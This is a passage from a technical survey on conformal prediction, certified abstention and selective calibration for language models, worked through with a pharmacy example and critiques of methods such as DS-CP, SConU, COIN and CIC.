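Suppose the second option is right and this question sets the cut-off. At $T = 2$, the pharmacy would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.196. If it then ran the model at $T = 0.5$ with the same cut-off, the right answer would have a probability of 0.018 and drop out of the set. MMLU-Pro is hard for these models, so 90% coverage depends on including many right answers that are not the model's first choice. A low temperature pushes the probabilities of those answers towards zero.

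On an easy task, a temperature mismatch can instead leave the prediction set empty. If the first option is right and its probability at $T = 0.5$ sets the cut-off, the cut-off is 0.973. No option reaches that at $T = 2$, so the set is empty. This probably explains the results for Qwen2.5-7B at 4-bit precision on DBpedia-14, where coverage with mismatched thresholds averaged 0.567 over the four temperatures. With the worst threshold for each temperature, coverage was 0.220 and the average set held 0.22 options, so most sets must have been empty.

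The effect of quantization is harder to predict, because rounding the weights changes the logits themselves and can change their order. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either temperature or precision is enough to cause failures, but their averages don't fully separate the two. When they held the deployment temperature at 0.5 to study quantization, nine of the eleven mismatched thresholds still came from other temperatures.

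Coverage also depends on the choice of nonconformity score. On MMLU-Pro, average coverage with mismatched thresholds was 0.73 for APS and 0.88 for RAPS. RAPS may be more stable because its penalty depends on an option's rank, which temperature rarely changes.

### What the maximum threshold costs

One repair is to fit a separate threshold for each of the twelve settings and use the highest for all of them. A higher threshold keeps every option that a lower one keeps, so coverage is at least 90% at each setting, provided the questions remain exchangeable.

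At 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, this repair increased the average MMLU-Pro set only from 7.1 to 7.5 options, because the highest threshold usually came from that temperature anyway. Averaged over all four temperatures, sets grew much more, from 6.2–7.8 options, depending on the model, to 8.6–9.3, and coverage rose to 97–99%. MMLU-Pro questions have about 9.5 options on average, so these sets excluded very few.

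A single threshold fitted to the pooled held-out scores from all twelve settings still had coverage of only 0.686 on MMLU-Pro at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. A pooled threshold guarantees coverage only on average across settings, and only if the system uses those settings in the same proportions as the held-out scores.

An operator who knows the new setting can do better by rerunning the model on the held-out questions and fitting a new threshold. This takes computing time but no new labels, since the correct answers don't change. The maximum threshold is for operators who don't know which setting is in use, perhaps because another company runs the model.

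### Weighting the held-out examples

Running the old questions again doesn't help when nurses start to ask different ones. If only the mix of questions has changed, however, the operator can weight the held-out questions by the density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ of new to old frequency, as in the earlier correction for covariate shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, prove that this restores the guarantee. For a new input $x$, the held-out score $S_i$ gets the weight

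$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}.$$

The threshold is the lowest score for which the weights of all scores up to and including it sum to at least $1-\alpha$. The new input also has a weight, $w(x)$ divided by the same sum as the other weights. The score of its correct answer is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite. If every $w$ is 1, each weight is $1/(n+1)$ and the threshold is the usual one.

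Suppose 90% of the pharmacy's held-out questions are about doses and 10% are about interactions, but the two kinds are now equally common. Without weights, the cut-off is 0.53 and coverage on the new mix is 71%. The density ratios are 0.56 for doses and 5 for interactions, and weighting by them lowers the cut-off to 0.20. This restores average coverage to 90%, but the guarantee is still marginal, so coverage can differ between the two kinds of question, and here it is 100% for doses and 80% for interactions.

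With few held-out questions, the weighted method can return every option. If the pharmacy has only 18 dose questions and 2 interaction questions, their density ratios add up to 20. A new interaction question adds 5, so its infinite score has a weight of 5/25, or 20%. The finite scores have only the other 80%, which is less than the required 90%, so the set contains all four options. The pharmacy needs at least 45 held-out questions in these proportions to avoid this.

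Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They drew some of the test examples unevenly to create a shift, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a coverage target of 90%.

| Test | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary method | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary method | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

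The researchers knew the true weights only because they created the shift themselves. To estimate weights, they trained a classifier to tell the old inputs from the new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability $\hat{p}$ of being new, the odds $\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})$ can serve as its weight. These odds estimate the true weight up to a constant factor, which doesn't affect the result. This method requires a batch of new inputs but not their labels.

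However, coverage varied more between trials, as it would with a smaller held-out set. A random forest classifier also produced some much longer intervals. About 2% of its probabilities were exactly 1, which would make the weight infinite, so the researchers limited them to between 0.01 and 0.99.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same weighted algorithm for label shift.

### Density ratios for text

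The wing sections had five measurements each, but a prompt to a language model can be almost any text. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that estimating a density ratio directly from text is infeasible. A new prompt can also have a far higher ratio than any held-out prompt, in which case the weighted method returns every option.

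Their method, DS-CP, presented at ICML 2026, changes two things. First, it uses a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents the prompt's meaning, and a classifier estimates the density ratios from these embeddings. Second, it replaces the new prompt's own weight, $w(x)$, with a fixed number $\lambda$, by default the largest weight of any held-out prompt, so all prompts in a batch share one threshold.

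Suppose 1,000 held-out prompts have ratios that add up to 1,000, with a maximum of 5, and an unusual new prompt has a ratio of 1,000. The ordinary weighted method gives the infinite score half of the total weight and returns every option. DS-CP gives it 5/1,005, or about 0.5%, and returns a set of ordinary size. The smaller set is more useful if the model handles the unusual prompt about as well as the others, but otherwise the operator loses the warning that a full set of options would have given.

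The researchers tested DS-CP on six-option MMLU questions from 17 subjects. They fitted the threshold on one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects and 16 open models, with a target of 90%. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several models missed the target on more than half. DS-CP raised the median coverage of every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, but its prediction sets were modestly larger. The researchers compared it mainly with ordinary conformal prediction, so the results don't show whether it beats other ways of restoring coverage.

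How much larger the prediction sets become depends on the effective number of held-out prompts, $n_{\text{eff}} = (\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. Lin and colleagues prove that with the default $\lambda$, the weight on the infinite score lies between $1/(n_{\text{eff}}+1)$ and $1/(\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}+1)$. For a 90% target, every set therefore contains all options when $n_{\text{eff}}$ is below 9, and the threshold is always finite when $n_{\text{eff}}$ is at least 81.

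DS-CP does not fully restore the guarantee. Its coverage can still fall below 90%, and the possible shortfall depends on how much the nonconformity scores differ between the held-out prompts and the new one. The shortfall is small if prompts with similar embeddings have similar scores. But embeddings mainly represent a question's topic, and two questions about the same drug can differ greatly in difficulty.

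### Bounds without exchangeability

The theory behind DS-CP extends a more general result by Barber and colleagues, which puts a limit on the loss of coverage for any kind of change. The operator gives each held-out example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, and the new example gets a weight of 1. Coverage is then at least

$$1 - \alpha - \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i}.$$

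Here $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the joint distributions of the scores before and after held-out example $i$ and the new example swap places. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the examples are exchangeable, every $d_i$ is 0 and the weights cause no loss of coverage.

The bound can be too weak to be useful. In the pharmacy that fitted its threshold on dose questions alone, the score distributions for dose and interaction questions are 0.5 apart. For independent questions, a distance of $t$ between two score distributions gives a $d_i$ of at most $2t - t^2$, or 0.75 here. The bound therefore guarantees only 15% coverage for interaction questions, while actual coverage is 45%. In practice the operator couldn't calculate the 15%, because the scores of right answers to new questions are unknown.

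The result is more helpful as a guide to choosing weights when change is gradual. An operator can multiply the weight by a constant such as 0.99 for each step back in time. A question from 100 steps ago then has a weight of 0.37, and one from 500 steps ago has less than 0.01. On Australian electricity use records, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below 90% coverage for a long period, while the weighted method stayed close to the target.

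A decay factor of 0.99 limits the effective sample to about 200 examples, however many years of data are available. Lower weights on the held-out examples make the prediction sets larger. If all those weights are zero, the bound guarantees coverage at the target rate only because every set contains every possible answer.

### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

The operator can also correct the threshold after seeing its mistakes. Gibbs and Candès proposed this in 2021 under the name adaptive conformal inference. Barber and colleagues describe it as comparing the coverage achieved so far with the target and then changing the error rate used for the next prediction. A simple version of the update is

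$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the error rate used at step $t$, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if not, and $\gamma$ controls the speed. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, each success raises the error rate by 0.001 and makes later sets slightly smaller. Each miss lowers it by 0.009 and makes them larger. Nine successes and one miss cancel out.

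This works without exchangeability. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the system returns every option and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises. If $\alpha_t$ goes above 1, the system returns an empty set and always misses, so $\alpha_t$ falls. Because $\alpha_t$ can't move far outside this range, the overall miss rate stays close to the target over many questions. Starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, it is within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 questions and within 0.9 points after 10,000.

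The guarantee concerns average coverage over time, so it gives little assurance about the next question. A system that returned every option for nine questions and an empty set for the tenth would have exactly 90% coverage. The method also needs the right answer soon after each prediction. Electricity companies get it automatically when they measure actual use, but the pharmacy would have to pay a pharmacist to check the answers.

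### Refusing questions that look different

Another approach is to test each new question and refuse it if it looks too different from the held-out ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, a paper from the ACL language-processing conference, measure the uncertainty $u$ of a language model on each question by the entropy of its answers. They then compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : u_i \ge u_{\text{new}}\}}{N+1},$$

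where $N$ is the number of held-out questions and the second term in the numerator counts those with at least as much uncertainty as the new one. With 99 held-out questions, of which three are at least as uncertain, $p$ is 4/100. If the operator refuses questions with $p$ of 0.05 or less, the system refuses this one. At most 5% of questions that are exchangeable with the held-out set would meet the same fate, which is the price when nothing has changed.

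The researchers fitted a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B on psychology questions from MMLU-Pro and used it on 13 other subjects. They allowed the prediction sets to miss the right answer up to 28% of the time, but most subjects exceeded this limit, and in maths the sets missed 83% of the right answers. After the test removed outliers, the figure for maths was 15%. Some subjects still exceeded the limit slightly when the held-out questions were different. A stricter version corrected this by counting a held-out question only if its own prediction set, built from the other held-out questions, contained the right answer.

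These error rates, like any selective risk, cover only the questions the system kept, so they mean little without the answer rate. When psychology or biology was the held-out subject, the stricter version left sets of exactly one option, most of them with no errors, so it probably kept mainly the easiest questions.

Wang and colleagues also report that ordinary conformal prediction exceeded its error limit within single subjects, but the evidence is weak. For Qwen-2-7B on health questions, the error rate averaged 10.19% against a limit of 10%, while individual trials typically varied by almost three percentage points. The failures between subjects are far too large to be due to chance.

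The test can detect a change only if the change makes the model more uncertain. A model can be confident about inputs for which none of its answers is right, as the image classifiers trained on digits were, so such inputs would pass the test.

### When there is nothing to compare with

None of these repairs can supply evidence about a kind of question missing from the held-out set. If the pharmacy has no labelled interaction questions, the density ratio for a new one is infinite and the weighted method can only return every option. DS-CP may return a short list, but without a guarantee that it contains the right answer. SConU may refuse the question, which is safer but leaves a pharmacist to answer it. Adaptive conformal inference can eventually restore average coverage, but only after it has made enough mistakes and someone has labelled them.

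Without labels after deployment, these repairs also cannot detect a change in the correct answers, such as the hospital's new first-choice drug. The estimated weights stay close to 1, the uncertainty test finds no outliers, and adaptive conformal inference cannot count errors. Every prediction set for questions about that drug could miss the new answer without triggering an automatic check.

A modest number of new labels solves much of this. If a pharmacist labels 100 randomly chosen recent questions, the pharmacy can fit a new threshold on those alone. Average coverage is then at least 90% again, as long as later questions are exchangeable with these 100. The true coverage of that particular threshold could still easily be anywhere from 84% to 95%.

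## Can a guarantee hold for just the answers a system chooses to give?

A guarantee can hold for just the answers a system chooses to give, but a guarantee about all inputs does not ensure this. The inputs the system chooses to answer are a different population from all the inputs it receives.

Suppose the pharmacy's prediction sets have 90% coverage over 1,000 questions, so 100 sets miss the right answer. The system answers the nurse directly whenever a set has only one option, which happens for 400 questions. The other 600 sets are longer, and 95% of them contain the right answer, which leaves 30 misses. The remaining 70 misses are all in one-option sets, so 17.5% of the direct answers are wrong. In the worst case, all 100 misses would be in one-option sets, and 25% of the direct answers would be wrong. Qwen's and Jais's results on medical questions also showed that marginal coverage doesn't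 carry over to subsets.

The same problem arises whenever people focus on cases that look interesting. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that coverage among such cases may be far below the nominal rate.

### Coverage for selected inputs

If the selection rule is fixed in advance and depends only on the question and the model's output, the pharmacy can use the same fix as for dose and interaction questions. It treats the questions that pass the rule as a group and fits a separate threshold on the held-out questions in that group, which brings coverage among selected questions back to at least 90%.

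This doesn't work for one-option sets, because the threshold itself decides which sets have one option. If the pharmacy raises the threshold to include more right answers, some one-option sets gain a second option and drop out of the selected group. A rule like "act on today's ten most confident answers" has a similar problem, since whether a question is selected depends on the other questions. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version of conformal prediction for these cases. It computes a separate threshold for each candidate answer, using only the held-out examples that are still exchangeable with the new one after selection.

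The resulting property is called selection-conditional coverage, and *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) defines it at several levels of strictness. Suppose 50 questions arrive in a batch. The weakest version guarantees 90% coverage for a question given that the system selected it, regardless of which others it selected. A stricter version guarantees 90% given that the system selected exactly ten questions, and the strictest given that it selected one particular group of ten. The weakest version allows poor coverage in batches where the system selects few questions, as long as higher coverage in other batches makes up for it.

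A prediction set with several options can include the correct answer without identifying it, so 90% coverage among selected questions does not imply 90% accuracy. A system that has to give a single answer needs a bound on how often that answer is wrong.

### Two bounds that are easy to confuse

One kind of bound limits the chance that the system answers a question and gets it wrong. The other limits the error rate among the answers it gives, which is the selective risk:

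$$\Pr(\text{answers and is wrong}) \le \alpha, \qquad \Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{answers}) \le \alpha.$$

The first probability, the joint error rate, equals the answer rate times the selective risk. A 5% bound on the joint error rate therefore allows very different selective risks, depending on the answer rate.

| Answer rate | Error rate allowed among given answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
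| 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 100% |

A system that answers one question in twenty could get every answer wrong and still satisfy the first bound.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use the first kind. Their system samples several answers from a model, asks the model how many of them agree, and abstains if the best-supported answer has too few matches. To set the threshold, they use conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction from missed answers to other kinds of loss. If a threshold would let through $k$ wrong answers on $n$ held-out questions, it is acceptable when

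$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

At a confidence threshold of 0.95, the system answered 100 of the pharmacy's 200 questions from the first section and got 9 wrong. Under this bound, the threshold meets a 5% target because 10/201 is just under 5%, even though 9% of the answers given were wrong.

The method works because a stricter threshold only turns answers into abstentions, so the joint error rate can't rise. Selective risk can rise, however, if the answers removed are right. For this reason, Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, note that the standard theorem for conformal risk control doesn't apply directly to selective risk.

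In tests with Google's Gemini Pro, conformal abstention reliably kept the joint error rate within its limit. On a dataset with long answers, it abstained less often than methods based on word probabilities, and on one with short answers, it abstained about as often. The basic bound holds on average over held-out sets. One variant gives a bound that holds with 95% confidence by splitting the held-out examples into three parts and using the strictest of the three thresholds, but it guarantees only a joint error rate below 2.7 times the target.

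Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the conditional probability is more useful, because users can see whether the model answered. The operator picks an answer rate instead of an error rate. The method sets a threshold that achieves this rate, to within $1/(n+1)$ on average, and then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the expected accuracy of the given answers. Suppose a model would get 60% of questions right if it answered them all. If it answers only half of them, and that half includes 75% of the questions it would get right, the accuracy of the given answers is 0.75 × 0.60 / 0.50, or 90%.

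The derivation treats the model's accuracy on the held-out questions as its true accuracy. With 200 held-out questions, a measured accuracy of 60% could easily be off by seven percentage points, so the result is an estimate and not a strict lower bound.

Much of the paper concerns a better confidence score, based on how strongly the layers thought to store facts change the model's internal state, how far they change its direction, and how closely the state resembles those behind earlier right answers. With Gemma-3-4B, the score had an AUROC of 0.86 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 0.70 for the best competing score. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the gain was only from 0.71 to 0.72. Some of the advantage may come from training on labelled examples, which the competing scores in this comparison did not have. Across six datasets,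 the answers the system chose to give were right 75% of the time on average.

### Bounding the error rate among given answers

To bound selective risk, an operator can fix a threshold, collect the held-out answers that pass it and count the wrong ones. The true error rate could be higher than the observed one, so the operator calculates how high it could plausibly be.

The simplest case is a run without errors. If the true error rate is $r$, the chance of no errors in $m$ independent answers is $(1-r)^m$. With $r = 0.05$ and $m = 59$, this is 4.85%, and it is lower for any higher error rate. So 59 right answers out of 59 support an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. With 58, the chance is 5.1%, which is slightly too high. If one answer is wrong, the operator needs 93 accepted answers for the same conclusion, and if two are wrong, 124. Supporting an error rate below 1% with the same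 confidence requires 299 answers without an error.

For $k$ errors in $m$ answers, the upper bound with confidence $1-\delta$ is the value of $r$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} r^j (1-r)^{m-j} = \delta.$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. Applied to the pharmacy's 200 questions, one threshold at a time, it gives these results.

| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers | Observed error rate | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
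|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 9 | 9% | 15% |
| 0.85 | 150 | 19 | 13% | 18% |
| 0.70 | 180 | 31 | 17% | 23% |
| 0.50 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 25% |

Hoeffding's bound is a simpler but looser formula that adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$ to the observed error rate. It gives 21% for the first row, and it requires 600 error-free answers, instead of 59, to support an error rate below 5%.

The confidence level refers to the draw of held-out questions. If many pharmacies followed this procedure with a threshold fixed in advance, at most 5% of them would get a bound below their true error rate. This guarantee is stronger than the average one in conformal prediction because it applies to the threshold the pharmacy will actually use. It also requires a stronger assumption, that the held-out answers are independent. Repeated attempts at the same question are not independent, so *Risk-Controlled Selective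 LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) keeps one answer per problem or reduces the counts to allow for the repeats.

### The correction for trying many thresholds

In practice, operators test many thresholds and, among those that pass, use the one that lets the system answer the most questions. Each added threshold is another chance for one to pass by luck. Suppose 20 thresholds all have true error rates just above 5%, and each has nearly a 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be about 64%. Thresholds share most of their answers, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

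The standard fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each one must pass at 99.75% confidence instead of 95%, and a threshold with no errors needs 117 answers to pass instead of 59. The operator must choose the list of thresholds without looking at the held-out labels.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing $\delta$. The operator tests thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full 95% confidence, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. With a target of 20%, the pharmacy's thresholds of 0.95 and 0.85 pass and 0.70 fails, so the pharmacy uses 0.85 and answers 75% of questions.

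The strictest thresholds may accept so few answers that they fail the test even without errors, which would end the sequence immediately. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that *Learn then Test*, a general method for this kind of problem, can skip these thresholds. Zong and colleagues, whose I-CALM prompts appeared earlier, start testing at several places in the list and divide $\delta$ among them, so that one unlucky failure near the strict end doesn't end all the testing.

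A third option is to choose the threshold on one batch of labelled questions and compute the bound on another. This requires an extra batch of labels, but the bound needs no correction because it is computed for only one threshold. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves a guarantee for this method and for the Bonferroni version.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this approach to deep neural networks in 2017. Their algorithm finds a threshold by binary search, halving the range at each step. With 5,000 held-out images, the search takes only 13 tests, so the algorithm divides $\delta$ by 13. The CIFAR-10 results in the first section came from this algorithm, with error targets of 5% and 1% at 99.9% confidence. On ImageNet, the network accepted almost 60% of photos, and the algorithm guaranteed that the right label was among the network's top five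 for at least 98% of those accepted.

The proof assumes the 13 thresholds are fixed in advance, but the search picks each one using earlier results from the same images, so the proof is incomplete. The measured error rates on separate test images were all below the bounds.

### COIN and CIC

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) computes a Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding bound at 95% confidence for each threshold on a language model's uncertainty. In tests on CommonsenseQA and on TriviaQA, where models write short answers, the average error rate over 100 random splits stayed below the target.

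COIN also kept more correct answers than conformal alignment, an earlier method that compares every new answer with the whole held-out set. With Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA and a 15% error target, COIN kept 85% of the correct answers, 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment.

With Vicuna-13B and a 25% target error rate, the looser Hoeffding bound kept a reported 92% of the right answers and Clopper–Pearson kept 79%, even though a looser bound can never accept more answers from the same data. The scoring probably explains this. A split counted as zero if its test error rate exceeded the target, and Clopper–Pearson's error rates exceed the target more often because they lie closer to it.

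*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) presents a method called CIC. Its theorem uses a list of thresholds fixed in advance and the Bonferroni correction. It guarantees with probability $1-\delta$ that CIC either finds no acceptable threshold or finds one with an error rate within the target.

Neither paper's practical procedure quite matches its guarantee. CIC's published algorithm tests every held-out score as a threshold at the full $\delta$ and keeps the loosest one that passes. The paper justifies this as fixed-sequence testing, which requires stopping at the first failure, but the algorithm keeps going. COIN's formula does require every stricter threshold to pass as well, but taken literally it would certify nothing, because a threshold that accepts only one or two answers can never pass. In practice, COIN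 also takes the loosest threshold that passes. Both procedures therefore give several unsafe thresholds a chance to pass by luck, even if the true error rate rises steadily as the system answers more. Skipping the thresholds that accept too few answers to pass, then stopping at the first failure, would make the procedures match their guarantees.

CIC's results also show a weakness in guaranteeing "no threshold or a safe one". With Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA and a 5% target, the method found a threshold in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average test error rate in those 14 was 5.5%. Even a valid method may return an unsafe threshold in 5 splits out of 100. If it finds a threshold in only 14, more than a third of those thresholds could be unsafe. A threshold that passes after many failed attempts, each with a new sample of questions, therefore deserves some suspicion.

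### A guarantee on average

Some methods guarantee a limit on selective risk only on average, so they can answer more questions. Linear expectation constraints (LEC) uses the loosest threshold for which the number of errors plus one is at most $\alpha$ times the number of accepted answers. With a 20% target, for example, it allows up to 9 errors in 50 accepted answers.

In a later paper, *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, much the same group (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) showed that this rule can miss its target. In their example, which has 25 independent held-out questions and a target of 20%, the error rate among given answers, calculated exactly, is 20.8%. This small excess proves that the rule has no general guarantee. Selective risk can go up and down as the threshold changes, so the loosest threshold that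 looks acceptable may look that way by luck.

Their repair starts from a stricter threshold, the anchor, already shown to be safe on a separate batch of labels. Suppose the anchor answers 60% of questions with an 8% error rate, and the target is 20%. Its reserve is then 0.60 × (0.20 − 0.08), or 0.072. The method may loosen the threshold to accept up to $h$ more of the $n$ held-out answers. The chance that a new question falls in this extra range is at most $h/(n+1)$. In the worst case all the extra answers are wrong, which uses up at most 0.8 × $h/(n+1)$ of the 0.072. With 999 held-out questions, the reserve therefore covers about 90 extra answers.

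This worst-case reasoning can make the system too cautious. Qwen2.5-32B got 16% of CommonsenseQA questions wrong overall, so it could have answered all of them within a 20% error target. But it answered only 67% with the anchor and 78% with the extended threshold, where its error rate was 7.8%. When the researchers picked the anchor for its answer rate instead of its reserve, the system answered nearly every question. Learn then Test, the older and simpler method, allowed more answers than the new one in 51 of 60 comparisons.

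### When almost nothing passes

A valid procedure may also return no acceptable threshold. The pharmacy's most confident 100 answers have an observed error rate of 9%, but the upper bound on their true error rate is 15%, so the pharmacy can't certify even a 10% target. If the true error rate is 9%, more labels would help certify the 10% target, but a 5% target would need a better model or a better ranking.

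Lowering the target error rate quickly reduces the share of inputs a system answers. With a guarantee at 99.9% confidence, Geifman and El-Yaniv's ResNet-50 answered 96% of ImageNet photos when the target error rate was 25%. It answered 65% at a target of 10%, 49% at 5% and 26% at 2%.

With a strict error target, a language model often can't give any answers under the guarantee. Dong and Shinnou set a 5% target on TriviaQA and found no acceptable threshold for Vicuna-7B in 99 of 100 splits. When they used Hoeffding's bound, they found none in any split for six of their seven models. Wang and colleagues report that with a 20% target, Qwen2.5-7B answered an average of 0.4% of TriviaQA questions under their certified method. Under LEC, which is uncertified, it answered 35%, with a measured error rate of 19.9%. The models got more questions wrong on TriviaQA than on CommonsenseQA, where the certified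 method answered far more. They ranked their answers about as well on both datasets, so poor ranking was not the only obstacle.

A low answer rate makes the bound harder to obtain. If the system accepts 1% of questions, the operator needs about 5,900 labelled questions to collect 59 accepted answers. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* compares corrections under such conditions in 300 trial calibrations. Bonferroni never certified a policy, while the best two fixed test orders certified one in 23 and 22 trials. With a target of 0.5%, no test order certified a policy.

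Separate guarantees for different groups lower the answer rate further, because each group needs its own test. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of correcting for multiple tests. On ARC, a set of school science questions, correcting for five simultaneous guarantees reduced the answer rate from 58% to 48%, and the error limits held in all 500 trials with or without the correction. On the 57 subjects of MMLU-Pro, dropping the correction raised the rate of violations from 0.6% to 14.0%. The system answered fewer than 2% of those questions, so neither version would have been much use.

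### Abstaining when the confidence is unreliable

All these methods withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, instead propose withholding predictions whose confidence is likely to be wrong. If a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer, the prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but a doctor needs to know that the risk is 30%.

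The researchers call their aim selective calibration. If $f(X)$ is the predicted probability of an event, $Y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, and $g(X) = 1$ means that the system accepts the input, they require

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X) = p,\; g(X) = 1] = p$$

for every probability $p$ that the system reports. In their simplest example, the inputs are of two kinds. The model's probabilities are exact for one kind and too low for the other, so a system that accepts only the first kind is perfectly calibrated. It accepts a prediction of 50% if the true chance is 50%, and rejects one of 90% if the true chance is higher. Like ordinary calibration, this does nothing to limit the error rate.

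Fisch and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and train a small separate network to find its unreliable predictions. The network uses the model's confidence and several measures of how unusual the input is. Its training data include artificially altered examples, such as rotated photos, so it can learn which changes make the confidence misleading. In tests on distorted photos and lung scans, the method reduced calibration error among accepted inputs by 18–25%, averaged over answer rates, compared with simpler rules such as accepting the most confident predictions.

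The researchers trained the selecting network on 6,282 lung scans from a national screening trial and tested it on 1,337 from Massachusetts General Hospital. Accepting only the most confident predictions left out a disproportionate share of the patients who developed cancer, for whom doctors most needed a prediction. The new method rejected relatively fewer of these patients. Selecting by confidence can cause the same problem with rare conditions in intensive care.

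The method's success depends on whether the artificial changes resemble the real ones, and the researchers had to design the changes by hand for each task. For the scans, they could only vary the mix of hospitals in the training data. The method has a guarantee for its answer rate. If the operator sets the threshold on 1,000 unlabelled inputs from the new population, the chance that the true answer rate is more than five percentage points below the target is less than 1%. There is no similar bound on the calibration error of the accepted predictions, so a hospital would have to check the probabilities against its own patients' outcomes, which for this model take six years to arrive.

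## Can one system be built to meet all three aims?

One system can meet all three aims on inputs that resemble its held-out examples, but it has to keep more than one number for each answer, because the kind of score that can have a calibration guarantee is a poor guide to which answers to give.

### What theory allows

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, studied which promises about a yes-or-no outcome can hold for every possible distribution of data. In the pharmacy, the outcome is whether the model's answer is right. They compared three things an operator might want to derive from a confidence score:

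- a calibrated score, which is within a small margin of the true accuracy at that score for at least $1-\alpha$ of answers;
- a confidence interval, such as 75% to 85%, which contains the true accuracy at that score for at least $1-\alpha$ of answers;
- a prediction set, which contains the outcome itself ("right", "wrong" or both) for at least $1-\alpha$ of answers.

Their first theorem shows how to convert calibrated scores into intervals and back. If the pharmacy's scores are within 0.05 of the true accuracy for 90% of answers, then an interval extending 0.05 on either side of the score contains the true accuracy for 90% of answers. Conversely, the midpoint of each interval can serve as a calibrated score, with a margin of half the length of the longest interval.

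The second theorem links intervals to prediction sets. If the score varies continuously, so that no value appears twice, then an interval that is valid for every distribution must also contain the outcome at least $1-\alpha$ of the time, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

To see why, imagine two hospitals. In the first, the true accuracy is 80% at every score. In the second, it is 100% at 80% of the score values and 0% at the rest, with no pattern to which values are which. Held-out examples from the two hospitals look the same because each score value appears only once. The pharmacy can't tell which hospital it is in, so its intervals have to be long enough for both.

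*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) gives a lower bound on the average length of such intervals. In the first hospital, a 90% interval must have an average length of at least 0.75, even with a million held-out examples.

Long intervals rule out a useful calibration guarantee for continuous scores, because the first theorem would turn such a guarantee into short intervals. That is why one-to-one rescalings can't ensure a low ECE. These include temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities. Gupta and colleagues prove that a guarantee whose margin shrinks to zero as data accumulate requires a score with at most countably many values (values that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). Binning produces such a score. Many held-out answers share each value, so the pharmacy can count how many of them were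 right.

These are worst-case results. Temperature scaling often works well in practice, as in the tests by Guo and colleagues, because accuracy usually changes smoothly with the score. The theorem only means that nobody can guarantee it will work well for all data.

Prediction sets can have a guarantee whatever score is used, because the pharmacy can compare the prediction set for each held-out case with the observed outcome. But it never observes the true accuracy at a single score.

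Even with bins, the guaranteed margin is wide when there are few labels. With 10 bins and 100 held-out answers in each, the bound from Gupta and colleagues is about 31 percentage points either way for a bin with 80% accuracy, with 90% confidence that the bounds hold for all bins at once. With 1,000 answers per bin, it is 6 points.

### Binned scores and ties

Binning gives many answers the same score. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for selective prediction because choosing among tied answers is effectively random.

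Model B from the earlier comparison gave half of its 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. These two values could be the binned version of a finer score. Suppose the finer score splits the answers into quarters like this.

| Quarter, by fine score | Right answers out of 250 | Accuracy | Binned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 240 | 96% | 0.9 |
| Second | 210 | 84% | 0.9 |
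| Third | 150 | 60% | 0.5 |
| Lowest | 100 | 40% | 0.5 |

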